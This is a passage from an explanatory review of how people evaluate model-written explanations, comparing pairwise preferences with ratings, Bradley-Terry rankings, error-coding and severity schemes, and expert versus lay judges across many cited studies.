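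In one of the study's examples, workers preferred a weak explanation. The question is "What is the result of applying for job?" and the answer is "being employed". GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." This repeats the question and answer and adds a remark that explains nothing. All three workers preferred it to the CoS-E explanation, "being employed applying for job", and two of the three preferred it to ECQA's, even though ECQA's mentions that an interview comes between applying and being employed.

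Raters preferred GPT-3's explanations to those from CoS-E in 79 percent of comparisons, yet fewer than half of those GPT-3 explanations satisfied all three raters. A preferred explanation may still be inadequate, and raters can detect this only by judging it on its own.

The ratings and the direct comparison differed on which explanations were better. GPT-3's explanations had a large lead over ECQA's in average acceptability (0.5 to 0.1), but the direct comparison was a draw. Grammar may be part of the reason. ECQA scored 0.1 for grammar against GPT-3's 1.0, and the instructions for the comparison told workers to ignore minor mistakes. Of the criteria that the researchers correlated with acceptability, grammar had the strongest link (0.31) and new information the weakest (0.05). On e-SNLI, the human explanations led by 0.7 to 0.0 for acceptability but only by 50 percent to 41 percent in the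 comparison. Grammar can't explain that difference, because it was good in both sets of explanations.

People may also give too little weight to factual accuracy when they make an overall judgement, whether by scoring an output or choosing between two. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people's overall scores for model outputs under-represent factual errors and inconsistencies. The study concerned scores, but someone choosing between two fluent explanations could also overlook these problems.

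### From choices to a ranking

With more than two systems, researchers need a way to turn many separate choices into one ranking. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a single number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

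P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal strengths give 50 percent. An observed share *p* corresponds to a difference in strength equal to the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose annotators prefer A's explanations to B's 70 percent of the time, and B's to C's 80 percent of the time. The difference between A and B is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, and the difference between B and C is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Adding them puts A 2.23 above C. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2.23)), so A should beat C about 90 percent of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

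Researchers can skip many of the pairs, as long as some chain of comparisons links every system to every other. A program then estimates each system's strength by finding the values that make all the observed choices most likely. Ties require an addition to the model, such as a number for how readily people call two items equal.

The strengths have no zero point. If C is 0, B is 1.39 and A is 2.23, adding 100 to all three leaves every prediction unchanged. A might write excellent explanations or merely the least bad of the three. A high score on a leaderboard of such strengths means only that a system tends to beat the others on the list, although the scores can look like marks for quality.

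The model also uses one number per system, which may not be enough when people weigh several qualities differently. For example, three annotators, each with a different priority, might compare three explanations, X, Y and Z.

| Annotator's priority | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Detail | Y | Z | X |
| Clarity | Z | X | Y |

Explanation X beats Y by two votes to one, and Y beats Z by two votes to one. From these results the model predicts that X will beat Z 80 percent of the time, but Z beats X by two votes to one. If the model is given all three results, it gives the explanations equal strength and predicts 50 percent for every pair, which is also wrong. Each annotator has been consistent, but they want different things, so no single ranking can represent their preferences.

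Perfect circles like this are probably uncommon, but a milder version is easy to miss. If most annotators care about detail, the most detailed system will rank first, and the ranking won't show why. Researchers can test for this by collecting some choices for a pair that the model has only predicted, such as A and C, and checking whether the share is close to 90 percent. They can also ask annotators about one quality at a time.

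### The same texts, judged both ways

The best way to test how much the choice of design matters is to use several designs on the same texts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise preferences for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They converted the ratings into preferences by comparing the answers' scores. In 500 comparisons by people, these converted preferences disagreed with the direct ones 59 percent of the time.

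The ratings and the direct choices favoured opposite answers in only 14 percent of the comparisons. In the remaining disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. A fourth annotator's choices matched the verdict of three others only 63 percent of the time, even with half credit for some ties. Still, 41 percent agreement between the methods is poor, because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties would agree 33 percent of the time.

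The evaluation design could also affect which system came out ahead. Bansal and colleagues made two improved versions of Alpaca, one using ratings and the other using preferences, and measured how often each beat a third model. When people made direct choices, the preference-based version's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original Alpaca's, and the ratings-based version's was 5.3 points higher. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. That difference is too small to mean much, so neither version had a clear lead.

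At the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared evaluation methods on material closer to explanations. For *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, they had four models answer the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" from a short text, then picked one good and one bad answer from each model. Different people judged these eight answers by 5-point ratings, by yes-or-no questions, by picking the best and worst of four, or by comparing all 28 pairs. GPT-4 came first under every method, but the order below it varied. Pairwise comparison put the small model Luminous-Base second and Llama-2-70B third, while the ratings reversed them. This reversal could easily be chance, since only five people used each method and the two models' average ratings were 2.81 and 2.89 out of 5.

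GPT-4 ranked first in the pairwise comparisons, even though the good answer from each of the other three models won more often than GPT-4's good answer. It ranked first because its bad answer was still a proper answer, whereas Luminous-Base's bad answer was a column of letters. A win over a column of letters counts as much as a win over a decent explanation, so a model can top a ranking by never failing badly. That may be exactly what a user wants, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether a model avoided bad failures or wrote the best explanations. The ratings show the difference, since Luminous-Base averaged 4.22 for its good answer and 1.40 for its bad one.

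These participants took an average of 61 minutes to compare pairs and 26 minutes to give ratings. Three of the five found the comparisons tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim, which could make their choices less reliable. A single comparison can be quick, however. Workers in the GPT-3 study initially took about 30 seconds to compare two explanations and a minute to rate one, but each rating involved several questions.

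The most careful test so far is in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings of three types, with five experts for each type. Each expert first rated the 50 paintings of one type from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities. Because the experts and paintings stayed the same, neither can explain a difference between the two methods.

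The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely several people's rankings match, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, even though the experts had reference paintings to show them what each rating meant. The experts also rarely contradicted themselves when comparing. Between 0.1 and 4.5 percent of the triples that the researchers checked for each expert were circular, meaning that the expert preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

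But the comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. The experts could probably have compared fewer pairs, since a trial with a model's choices suggested that the ranking settles well before 612 pairs. Even so, the study doesn't show that comparisons are better value. The same money could have paid many more experts to give ratings, and averaging over more people also makes a ranking steadier.

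Pairwise comparison seems likely to bring some gain in agreement for explanations too, because the problem of strict and lenient raters is the same. In one of the researchers' breakdowns, the gain for paintings was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which suggests that comparing helps most where a criterion is vague. For explanations, that might be clarity or overall quality. Comparing would probably help less with correctness, which a knowledgeable annotator can often judge from one text. Long explanations are also harder to compare than paintings, because annotators have to read and remember them instead of seeing both at a glance. And unlike a painting, an explanation can be factually wrong, so annotators who agree closely may still all be mistaken.

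Zhao and colleagues ended up using both methods. They ordered the paintings by comparison, and used a few paintings whose ratings the experts had agreed on to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale. The same would work for explanations. If the comparisons include a few explanations that annotators have rated as clearly inadequate, adequate or excellent, a system's place in the ranking indicates roughly how good it is.

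### Comparing one quality at a time

A more specific question can make a preference easier to interpret. Besides asking which explanation was better overall, Cheng and colleagues asked which one stated the point of conflict, such as the size of the elephant. On everyday statements, the new method won 35 percent of these comparisons and lost 19 percent, with 46 percent tied. This result supports their view that the method helps by leading the model to the contradiction, an effect that the overall preference could not have shown.

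In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what might explain people's votes in existing pairwise comparisons. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and 80 from MT-Bench, a smaller test. The explanations were scored on twelve attributes, including correctness, completeness, repetition and plausibility. They then used a statistical model to predict people's votes from those scores.

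Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of preference. The study defines plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", but correct explanations usually sound right too, so a vote for one doesn't show whether the rater chose it for its correctness or its plausibility.

Li and colleagues also ranked the models on each attribute using Elo scores, a rating system from chess that is similar to Bradley-Terry. These rankings mostly resembled the one from people's votes. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1, all from 2023 or earlier, stayed in the top three, but their order changed with the attribute and the dataset. Claude-v1 did badly on repetition, and on MT-Bench GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic and on not contradicting itself. However, the scores behind these rankings came from three models acting as judges. The only human scores for the attributes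 came from three of the researchers, who annotated a sample, so the changes in order among the top three still need checking with a larger group of annotators.

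## What does error analysis find that a score does not?

A score can rank explanations without identifying their errors. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models explain how to find a fault in an electrical circuit and used three model judges to score the explanations. Experts then read the top-scoring quarter. For one of the three tasks, they found that some of these explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the scores did not reveal.

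### From a sample to a count

Error analysis usually goes through these steps:

1. Read a sample of explanations and note everything that is wrong, without fixed categories.
2. Group the notes into draft categories, often called codes.
3. Write a definition of each code, with an example that belongs and a near miss that doesn't.
4. Have two people code the same new explanations independently, and calculate how well they agree.
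5. Discuss the disagreements, merge or redefine codes, and try again on fresh explanations.
6. Once agreement is good, code the rest and count.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, applied roughly this procedure to ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The answers, which mix code with explanation, came from GPT-3.5, so the error rates are out of date, but the method is still useful.

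Two of the researchers first labelled five answers sentence by sentence and ended up with 24 codes. When they coded 20 new answers independently, their agreement coefficient was only 0.45. They reduced the list to 21 codes and recoded ten of the same answers, which raised agreement to 0.79, though they had just discussed those answers. They then reached a more convincing 0.83 on another 20 new answers, with a final list of 19 codes. They divided the remaining answers between them, so most of the 517 had a single coder.

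### Faults of content and faults of form

A list of codes should separate faults of content from faults of form. An editor can repair bad form, but finding a false cause takes somebody who knows the subject. For the question of why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, the codes might look like this:

| Kind | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | False statement | "Metal conducts heat more slowly than wood" |
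| Content | Wrong cause | "Metal is shinier than wood" |
| Content | Missing step | "Metal is a conductor" |
| Content | Unsupported claim | "Most people notice this by the age of three" |
| Content | Circularity | "Metal feels colder than wood does" |
| Form | Length | The right reason, given three times |
| Form | Irrelevance | "Wooden spoons don't scratch pans" |
| Form | Poor wording | "Metal it takes the heat more quick" |

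Circularity belongs under content, not under conciseness as in the Rubrik marking scheme, because cutting the repetition would leave no explanation at all.

One mistake often causes another. An explanation that starts from the claim that metal conducts heat slowly may go on to claim that the hand loses less heat to metal. A useful rule from *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, is to code the root cause and not its symptoms. Two human experts working together, GPT-5.2 and Claude each sorted 50 errors into that study's categories, and agreement between the people and the models was 0.57 or higher. But the coders started with known errors, so their agreement on the type of error doesn't show that they would have found the errors themselves.

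### Marking and weighting errors

A plain count gives the same weight to a false cause and a clumsy phrase. The Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme from machine translation therefore adds a severity to each error. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which professional translators highlight each span of faulty words and give it a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a purely subjective objection 0. Translators mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, the worst possible score.

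Suppose annotators apply these weights to two explanations of the spoons:

| Explanation | Errors | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The hand is warmer than both spoons. Metal draws heat out of it more slowly than wood, so the metal feels colder." | One major: "more slowly" | 5 |
| B: "The hand are warmer than both spoons, which often come in sets. Metal draws heat out of it more quicker than wood, so the metal feels colder to the person feeling it." | Four minor: "are", "which often come in sets", "more quicker", "to the person feeling it" | 4 |

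The totals are nearly equal, and one more clumsy phrase in B would make them the same. But A reads well and gets the physics backwards, so its developer has to find out why the model made that error. B explains the physics correctly and needs only copy editing, so its developer has to work on the model's style.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of translation systems with clear differences between them. They didn't base it on any measurement of harm to readers. The weight suits explanations less well because the steps of an explanation depend on one another, so one false cause can make the whole explanation worthless, whereas a mistranslated word often leaves the next sentence intact. A scheme for explanations could borrow the 25-point rule and give the worst score to any explanation whose main cause is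 false, while still counting 5 points for a false remark in passing.

Length also distorts error-based scores. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that a translation with two major errors loses 10 points, but loses 20 if the source text and its translation are repeated. Explanations of the same fact can differ far more in length than translations of the same sentence, so a long, sound explanation may contain enough minor errors to score worse than a short, false one. Dividing by length doesn't solve this, because padding an explanation would then reduce its penalty for giving a false cause.

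Keeping the totals separate is simpler. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) uses the weights 5 and 1 but calculates a total for each of accuracy, fluency and style. With this approach, explanation A would get 5 for content and 0 for form, and B would get 0 for content and 4 for form.

Kocmi and colleagues let the annotator decide how much each error matters, by marking it as major or minor, without a category, and then scoring the whole text from 0 to 100. They tested this method on 13 sets of translations, one of them by people, against an independent expert ranking. The annotators' overall scores ordered 94.9 percent of the pairs of sets as the experts did, the same as the full scheme, while totals calculated from the marked errors alone did worse. Applied to explanations, this method would let an annotator give A a very low score for its one error.

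A model judge's overall score may have little to do with the errors it lists. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, added an invented error to the error lists that three models had made for summaries and stories. The invented error covered the whole text and supposedly ruined its quality. Depending on the model and dataset, the score stayed the same in 29 to 81 percent of cases.

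### Similar scores, different faults

In *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment*, Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked models to interpret images and captions that involve metaphor, sarcasm or humour. In their dataset, V-FLUTE, the task is to decide whether an image supports or contradicts its caption and explain why. Two experts with a background in linguistics judged three models' explanations for 95 items. For each item, the experts first saw the image, the caption and the dataset's reference explanation. They could read the models' explanations only if they then chose the right answer.

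The experts called an explanation adequate if it was accurate, complete and concise. Otherwise they picked one of four faults:

- Hallucination: the explanation describes something that isn't in the image, such as a blunt tip on a sharp pencil.
- Unsound reasoning: a man in a boat holds a lot of money and a rising chart, and the model concludes that he is in rough waters.
- Incomplete reasoning: the explanation mentions two characters' tense faces but ignores the iceberg imagery that carries the metaphor.
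- Verbosity.

GPT-4's explanations were adequate 51 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a small LLaVA model trained on this kind of task and 30 percent for a larger one without that training. Agreement between the experts was moderate, at 0.47.

Hallucination was the most common fault in GPT-4's inadequate explanations, so its developers would need to improve how it reads images. In both LLaVA models the most common fault was unsound reasoning, and incomplete reasoning made up a larger share of the bigger model's errors. The two LLaVA models' adequacy rates, which are only four points apart, don't show this difference. The V-FLUTE experts rarely chose verbosity as the fault, whereas nearly all the models' bad explanations in the CUBE dataset failed on conciseness. But the V-FLUTE experts could name only one fault for each explanation, so a wordy explanation that also misread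 the image would probably count as a hallucination.

Saakyan and colleagues counted only explanations on which both experts agreed. The published percentages are consistent with 38 adequate explanations out of 75 for GPT-4, 25 out of 74 for the small LLaVA model and 20 out of 67 for the large one. That leaves 37 to 49 inadequate explanations per model, which is enough to identify a dominant fault but too few to rank the rarer ones.

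### Right answers with wrong reasons

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked language models whether a person or a machine had written a text, and why. Three annotators then judged whether the explanations were right. For GPT-4o, 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts divided as follows:

| Verdict and reasons | Machine-written texts | Human-written texts |
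|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right reasons | 51 | 41 |
| Right verdict, wrong reasons | 13 | 37 |
| Wrong verdict, right reasons | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict, wrong reasons | 28 | 20 |

GPT-4o gave more correct verdicts on human writing than on machine writing, 78 against 64. But when only correct verdicts with correct reasons are counted, it did better on machine writing, 51 against 41. Nearly half of its correct verdicts on human writing came with a bad explanation.

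When GPT-4o gave wrong reasons for a right verdict, 43 percent of the faults concerned logic or emotion, such as treating emotional complexity as proof of a human author. Another 33 percent concerned ambiguous features such as technical vocabulary, which experts and machines both use. Only 2 percent were hallucinations. Ji and colleagues describe hallucinations as frequent in such cases, but they counted between 2 and 6 percent for the three models in the breakdown. When the verdict was also wrong, hallucinations made up between 10 and 19 percent of the faults.

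The annotators' agreement was high (0.84), but all three were undergraduates who co-authored the study. To call a reason wrong, they had to know what distinguishes machine from human writing, which is hard even for specialists, so some of their agreement may come from shared assumptions.

A wrong explanation can also expose a wrong answer that has passed every check. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that use language models to fix faulty code and explain the fix. One fix passed all the available tests, but its explanation identified the bug as returning a stored piece of text. Returning the text was correct, and the bug was that the program never checked whether the text existed. The fix was also wrong, but the tests were too weak to catch it. Experts labelled 69.3 percent of 1,756 explanations from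 three such systems incorrect. They recorded only whether each explanation was correct, so the labels don't show which faults to repair first.

### Errors that satisfied readers missed

Kabir and colleagues found wrong information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77 percent. Of the incorrect answers, 54 percent contained a conceptual error, which mostly meant that the model had misunderstood the question. Factual errors appeared in 36 percent, faulty code in 28 percent and wrong terminology in 12 percent, and some answers had more than one type of error. Of the code errors, 48 percent were logic errors and only 2 percent were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once.

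Answers to the most viewed questions were correct more often than answers to the least viewed questions (55 percent versus 42 percent) but concise less often (16 percent versus 28 percent). A single overall score could easily have hidden both differences.

Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without labels showing which was which. They could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They still failed to spot the wrong answers 39 percent of the time, and several said that the thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 percent of cases, and 77 percent of those preferred answers were wrong. Choosing among ChatGPT's answers at random would have given about 63 percent, because five of the eight in the test were wrong.

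The programmers also had much less time per answer than the coders. They got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer, while the coding took 216 person-hours, or about 25 minutes per answer.

### Costs and blind spots

Few projects have time to spend 25 minutes on each explanation. Sorting explanations into correct and incorrect is quicker. Experts spent 178 hours labelling the code repairs, or about six minutes on each.

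The categories rarely transfer to another task. A category for misused programming libraries doesn't apply to the spoons example, and "hallucination" means contradicting an image in V-FLUTE but inventing a feature of a text in Ji and colleagues' work. The categories differ even between V-FLUTE and its text-only predecessor, *FLUTE* (2022), where the most common fault was "insufficient justification", which could cover both unsound and incomplete reasoning. Error rates from different studies therefore can't be ranked together.

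Annotators also overlook errors, even absurd ones. Kocmi and colleagues planted random words in some translations, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Professionals using the full scheme marked the planted error 76 percent of the time, and translators and bilingual speakers using the simpler scheme marked it 56 percent of the time, although many of those who didn't mark it still lowered their overall score. Two groups applying the full scheme to the same translations averaged 0.53 and 3.37 errors per passage. An error count therefore depends heavily on the annotators, and a low count may only mean that they were in a hurry.

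A good list of categories may help annotators notice more errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) derived 20 error patterns from 68 questions and answers about scientific papers. Ten other scientists then examined answers about their own papers. They noticed incorrect and incomplete answers unaided, but the list seemed to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had missed, though ten interviews are too few to establish this. Knowledge of the subject also mattered. A model developer and an expert both found an answer about the testing of a microphone array incomplete, but only the expert noticed an error in the order of events.

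Annotators agree least about where an error begins and ends. Kocmi and colleagues had people repeat their annotations with the full scheme after two months. Only 29 percent of the errors they marked overlapped at all with their earlier ones, and 8 percent also had the same severity and subcategory. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) reports a similar problem with highlighting evidence in medical records. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, agreement between two annotators was 53 for individual words but only 32 for exact passages.

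Whole sentences are probably a better unit than exact spans for labelling errors in explanations. Kabir and colleagues labelled sentences, so their coders never had to decide whether the error was "slowly", "more slowly" or "more slowly than wood". A short note can record which word is wrong. A missing step needs its own label because there are no words to highlight.

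## Who should judge: crowdworkers, experts or the intended readers?

A physicist will catch a false claim about heat that other annotators miss, but may be a poor judge of whether a ten-year-old would understand the corrected sentence. The choice of judges therefore limits which faults a study can find.

### What each group can see

Lay readers, including most crowdworkers, can judge whether they understand an explanation and whether it merely repeats the question, but often not whether it is true. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of a system's recommendations and favoured a version whose claims about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not have been correct.

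Experts can check the facts and notice what is missing. But they find it harder to ignore what they already know, so a physicist may not notice that an explanation leaves "conductivity" undefined.

Only the intended readers can say whether an explanation gave them information they needed. But people usually ask for an explanation because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to catch a false one. In the Stack Overflow study, the programmers who overlooked wrong answers were the kind of people who use such answers. Experts can also be intended readers, as when a doctor reads an explanation of a diagnosis.

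*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from physicians and laypeople on the same medical answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 30 questions that people had posted to a Reddit forum for medical advice. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and their ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT ahead on most measures. Ten laypeople rated the three models about equally on how easy the answers were to understand, how trustworthy they seemed and whether a patient could act on them.

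Physicians and laypeople answered different questions, so neither group was necessarily wrong. But someone choosing a medical chatbot from the lay ratings alone would have had little reason to prefer one model to another. Among ChatGPT's answers, the ones physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Perhaps complicated medical questions need complicated answers, but 30 questions are too few to tell.

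Technical language can make an explanation more plausible to non-experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical terminology may convince a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning. They argue that researchers should consider annotators' expertise when collecting and interpreting plausibility ratings.

### What experts and crowdworkers give as their reasons

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts to justify their choices in writing. After a paid pilot with 35 people, they hired 13 experts through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, a modest standard of expertise.

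The questions came from two Reddit forums, Explain Like I'm Five and AskHistorians. In 75 pairs, the experts compared a popular human answer with one from a long-outdated version of GPT-3. In the other 65, they compared two human answers, one with more upvotes. They chose the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question. The 260 judgements on these 140 pairs cost $845.

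| Field | Experts | Share of choices favouring GPT-3 over the human answer | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Computing | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 0.65 |

Averaged across fields, experts preferred GPT-3's answer 62 percent of the time, but the rate in individual fields ranged from 24 to 90 percent. The figure for law comes from one person judging ten questions, so it is very weak evidence about law. In history, the human answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's about 85, which probably helps explain why the historians preferred the human ones.

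Experts in the same field often disagreed. Xu and colleagues don't think this means one of them was mistaken, because one answer can be more complete than another but harder to follow, and an expert's training doesn't determine whether completeness or clarity matters more.

To see whether crowdworkers look for different things, the researchers coded 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 from crowdworkers who had judged WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding reason in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers were much more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand, and did so equally often.

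One expert rejected an answer about blood clots partly because it suggested that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't. The WebGPT workers generally checked facts against the documents the system had retrieved, so they could easily miss an error those documents didn't cover.

Another expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top and preferred the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave a single theory, but noted that both explanations left out genetics. The environmental cause was that the top of the head gets more sun, which is doubtful as a cause of this kind of baldness. The expert may have preferred the longer list of causes because it seemed more complete, whether or not the causes were true.

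The counts are weaker evidence than they look because the two groups judged different questions, with answers from different systems. The experts' form also included instructions to point out incorrect information and any part of the question that an answer had ignored. The experts' justifications averaged 174 words, compared with 46 for the crowdworkers, and longer responses to such instructions will naturally mention more errors.

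Length explains the deciding reasons less well, because ease of understanding was not a more frequent deciding reason in the experts' longer texts. Still, the difference between 12 and 6 justifications is small and could be chance. The results fit the view that experts care more about truth and completeness, but a proper test would give both groups the same explanations and the same form.

### The same explanations, judged by both groups

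Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). They took 20 exchanges from conversations in which people had asked a system to explain its prediction about a loan application or a person's risk of diabetes. The system had replied with fixed templates, so the researchers had a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series write a new reply for each exchange from the same information.

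Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the template and the model's version from 1 to 5. Both groups found the model's explanations more coherent, plausible and useful, but they differed on factual correctness:

| Annotators | Template | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts rated the model's explanations as less factual than the templates, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). Laypeople rated them as slightly more factual, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

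Laypeople and experts gave the model's explanations almost the same score, so fluent writing does not seem to have misled laypeople more than experts. They differed over the templates, which laypeople scored nearly a full point lower than experts did. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that the templates were sometimes technical and unpolished, so laypeople may have marked down accurate statements because they were badly worded. In a study that relies on lay ratings, laypeople can therefore underrate a correct explanation because of its style, as well as overrate a false one.

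Laypeople did overrate one type of explanation, which describes how much each piece of personal data pushed the prediction up or down. The model sometimes got the direction wrong because it misinterpreted the chart behind the explanation. Experts gave these explanations 2.35 on average and laypeople 3.29, and the laypeople still preferred them to the templates. The instructions told everyone to use only the information on the page, so the experts' advantage probably came from understanding the chart. (A technical fault had hidden the charts from some participants, and the researchers had to collect extra ratings.)

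Even the experts disagreed about factual correctness. Among the three who agreed most with one another, the agreement coefficient was 0.018, barely above chance, so a single expert's rating is weak evidence.

Hiring more laypeople doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of expertise, because averaging their ratings removes individual quirks but can't add knowledge that none of them has. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared lay and expert ratings of emotional-support messages rather than explanations. Even after averaging, the agreement coefficient between the two groups was only 0.41 to 0.53, depending on which quality was rated.

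### How much expertise is enough?

Someone with a doctorate in computer science may know little about the specific topic an explanation covers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied how closely annotators' expertise matched the topics of long, model-written computer science reports. The annotators, nearly all with doctorates, judged reports on existing questions in or near their own field, as well as reports on questions they had written themselves about subjects they knew intimately.

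The researchers then showed the annotators cases where a model judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. Annotators deferred to the model more often on the existing questions, and more often treated the disagreement as a matter of opinion on their own subjects. Their overall preferences also matched the model judge's scores less often on their own subjects (57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent on the existing questions), although with 60 to 75 comparisons in each condition, that gap could be due to chance.

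Hwang and colleagues recommend matching the judges' expertise to the purpose of the evaluation. They would recruit specialists to judge detailed content and have those specialists write the questions. They would use people from neighbouring fields to predict what a general researcher would think of a report, because a specialist's demands may not be typical.

Experts don't share a single standard either. In the main part of the study, two experts gave the same verdict on only 55 percent of pairs, where a tie from one and a win from the other counted as a disagreement. One annotator's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims. If a project relies on a single expert, its results will reflect that person's priorities as well as their knowledge.

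Experts also have to guess how useful an explanation is when it is meant for somebody else. Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, had seven models write explanations of 23 pathology reports for newly qualified residents. Five pathologists and three experienced clinicians rated the explanations, but no new residents did. The pathologists liked one model, a version of Qwen3, more than the clinicians did. Without residents' ratings, we can't tell which group better predicted what a beginner would find useful. Both groups could check the medical content, and a few residents could have reported whether they understood the explanations.

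### Explanations for a particular reader

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements from readers and from people guessing on their behalf. The researchers assembled 13,392 why-questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 explain each one for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. The scores are therefore for an old model.

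In the first study, people recruited online played the role of an educator. They saw one explanation at a time and said which of the three levels it suited. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided. For 400 questions, GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. People judged most of the explanations suitable for high school, whatever the intended level.

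The researchers also gathered explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and these matched their intended level 79 percent of the time. The comparison probably favours the gathered explanations, because their style alone could give away the level. The elementary ones came from Explain Like I'm Five and the graduate ones from journals and research papers, whereas the researchers told GPT-4 to leave out greetings and ornament because they wanted it to adapt the content and not just the tone. An annotator can also recognise the style of a journal article without knowing whether a graduate would learn anything from it.

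The second study therefore put the question to learners. The participants were adults whose education had ended at elementary school or high school, or who had a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Five people from each group answered for each of 40 questions, as follows:

1. The participant read an explanation from a randomly chosen level and said whether it introduced a concept that was new to them.
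2. If it didn't, they received the explanation from the next level up.
3. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected with something they already knew.
4. If it connected, the explanation counted as informative. If it didn't, they received the one from the next level down.

By this measure, the gathered explanations were 20 percent more informative than GPT-4's, in relative terms. Only 19 percent of GPT-4's explanations for physics graduates were both informative and written for their level.

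This measure depends on what readers already know, so questions that were easy for physicists probably account for part of the 19 percent. But the gathered explanations had the same disadvantage and still did better.

The researchers had also chosen GPT-4 explanations that people in the educator role had judged to be at the intended level. An explanation can evidently seem suited to a reader without giving that reader any new information.

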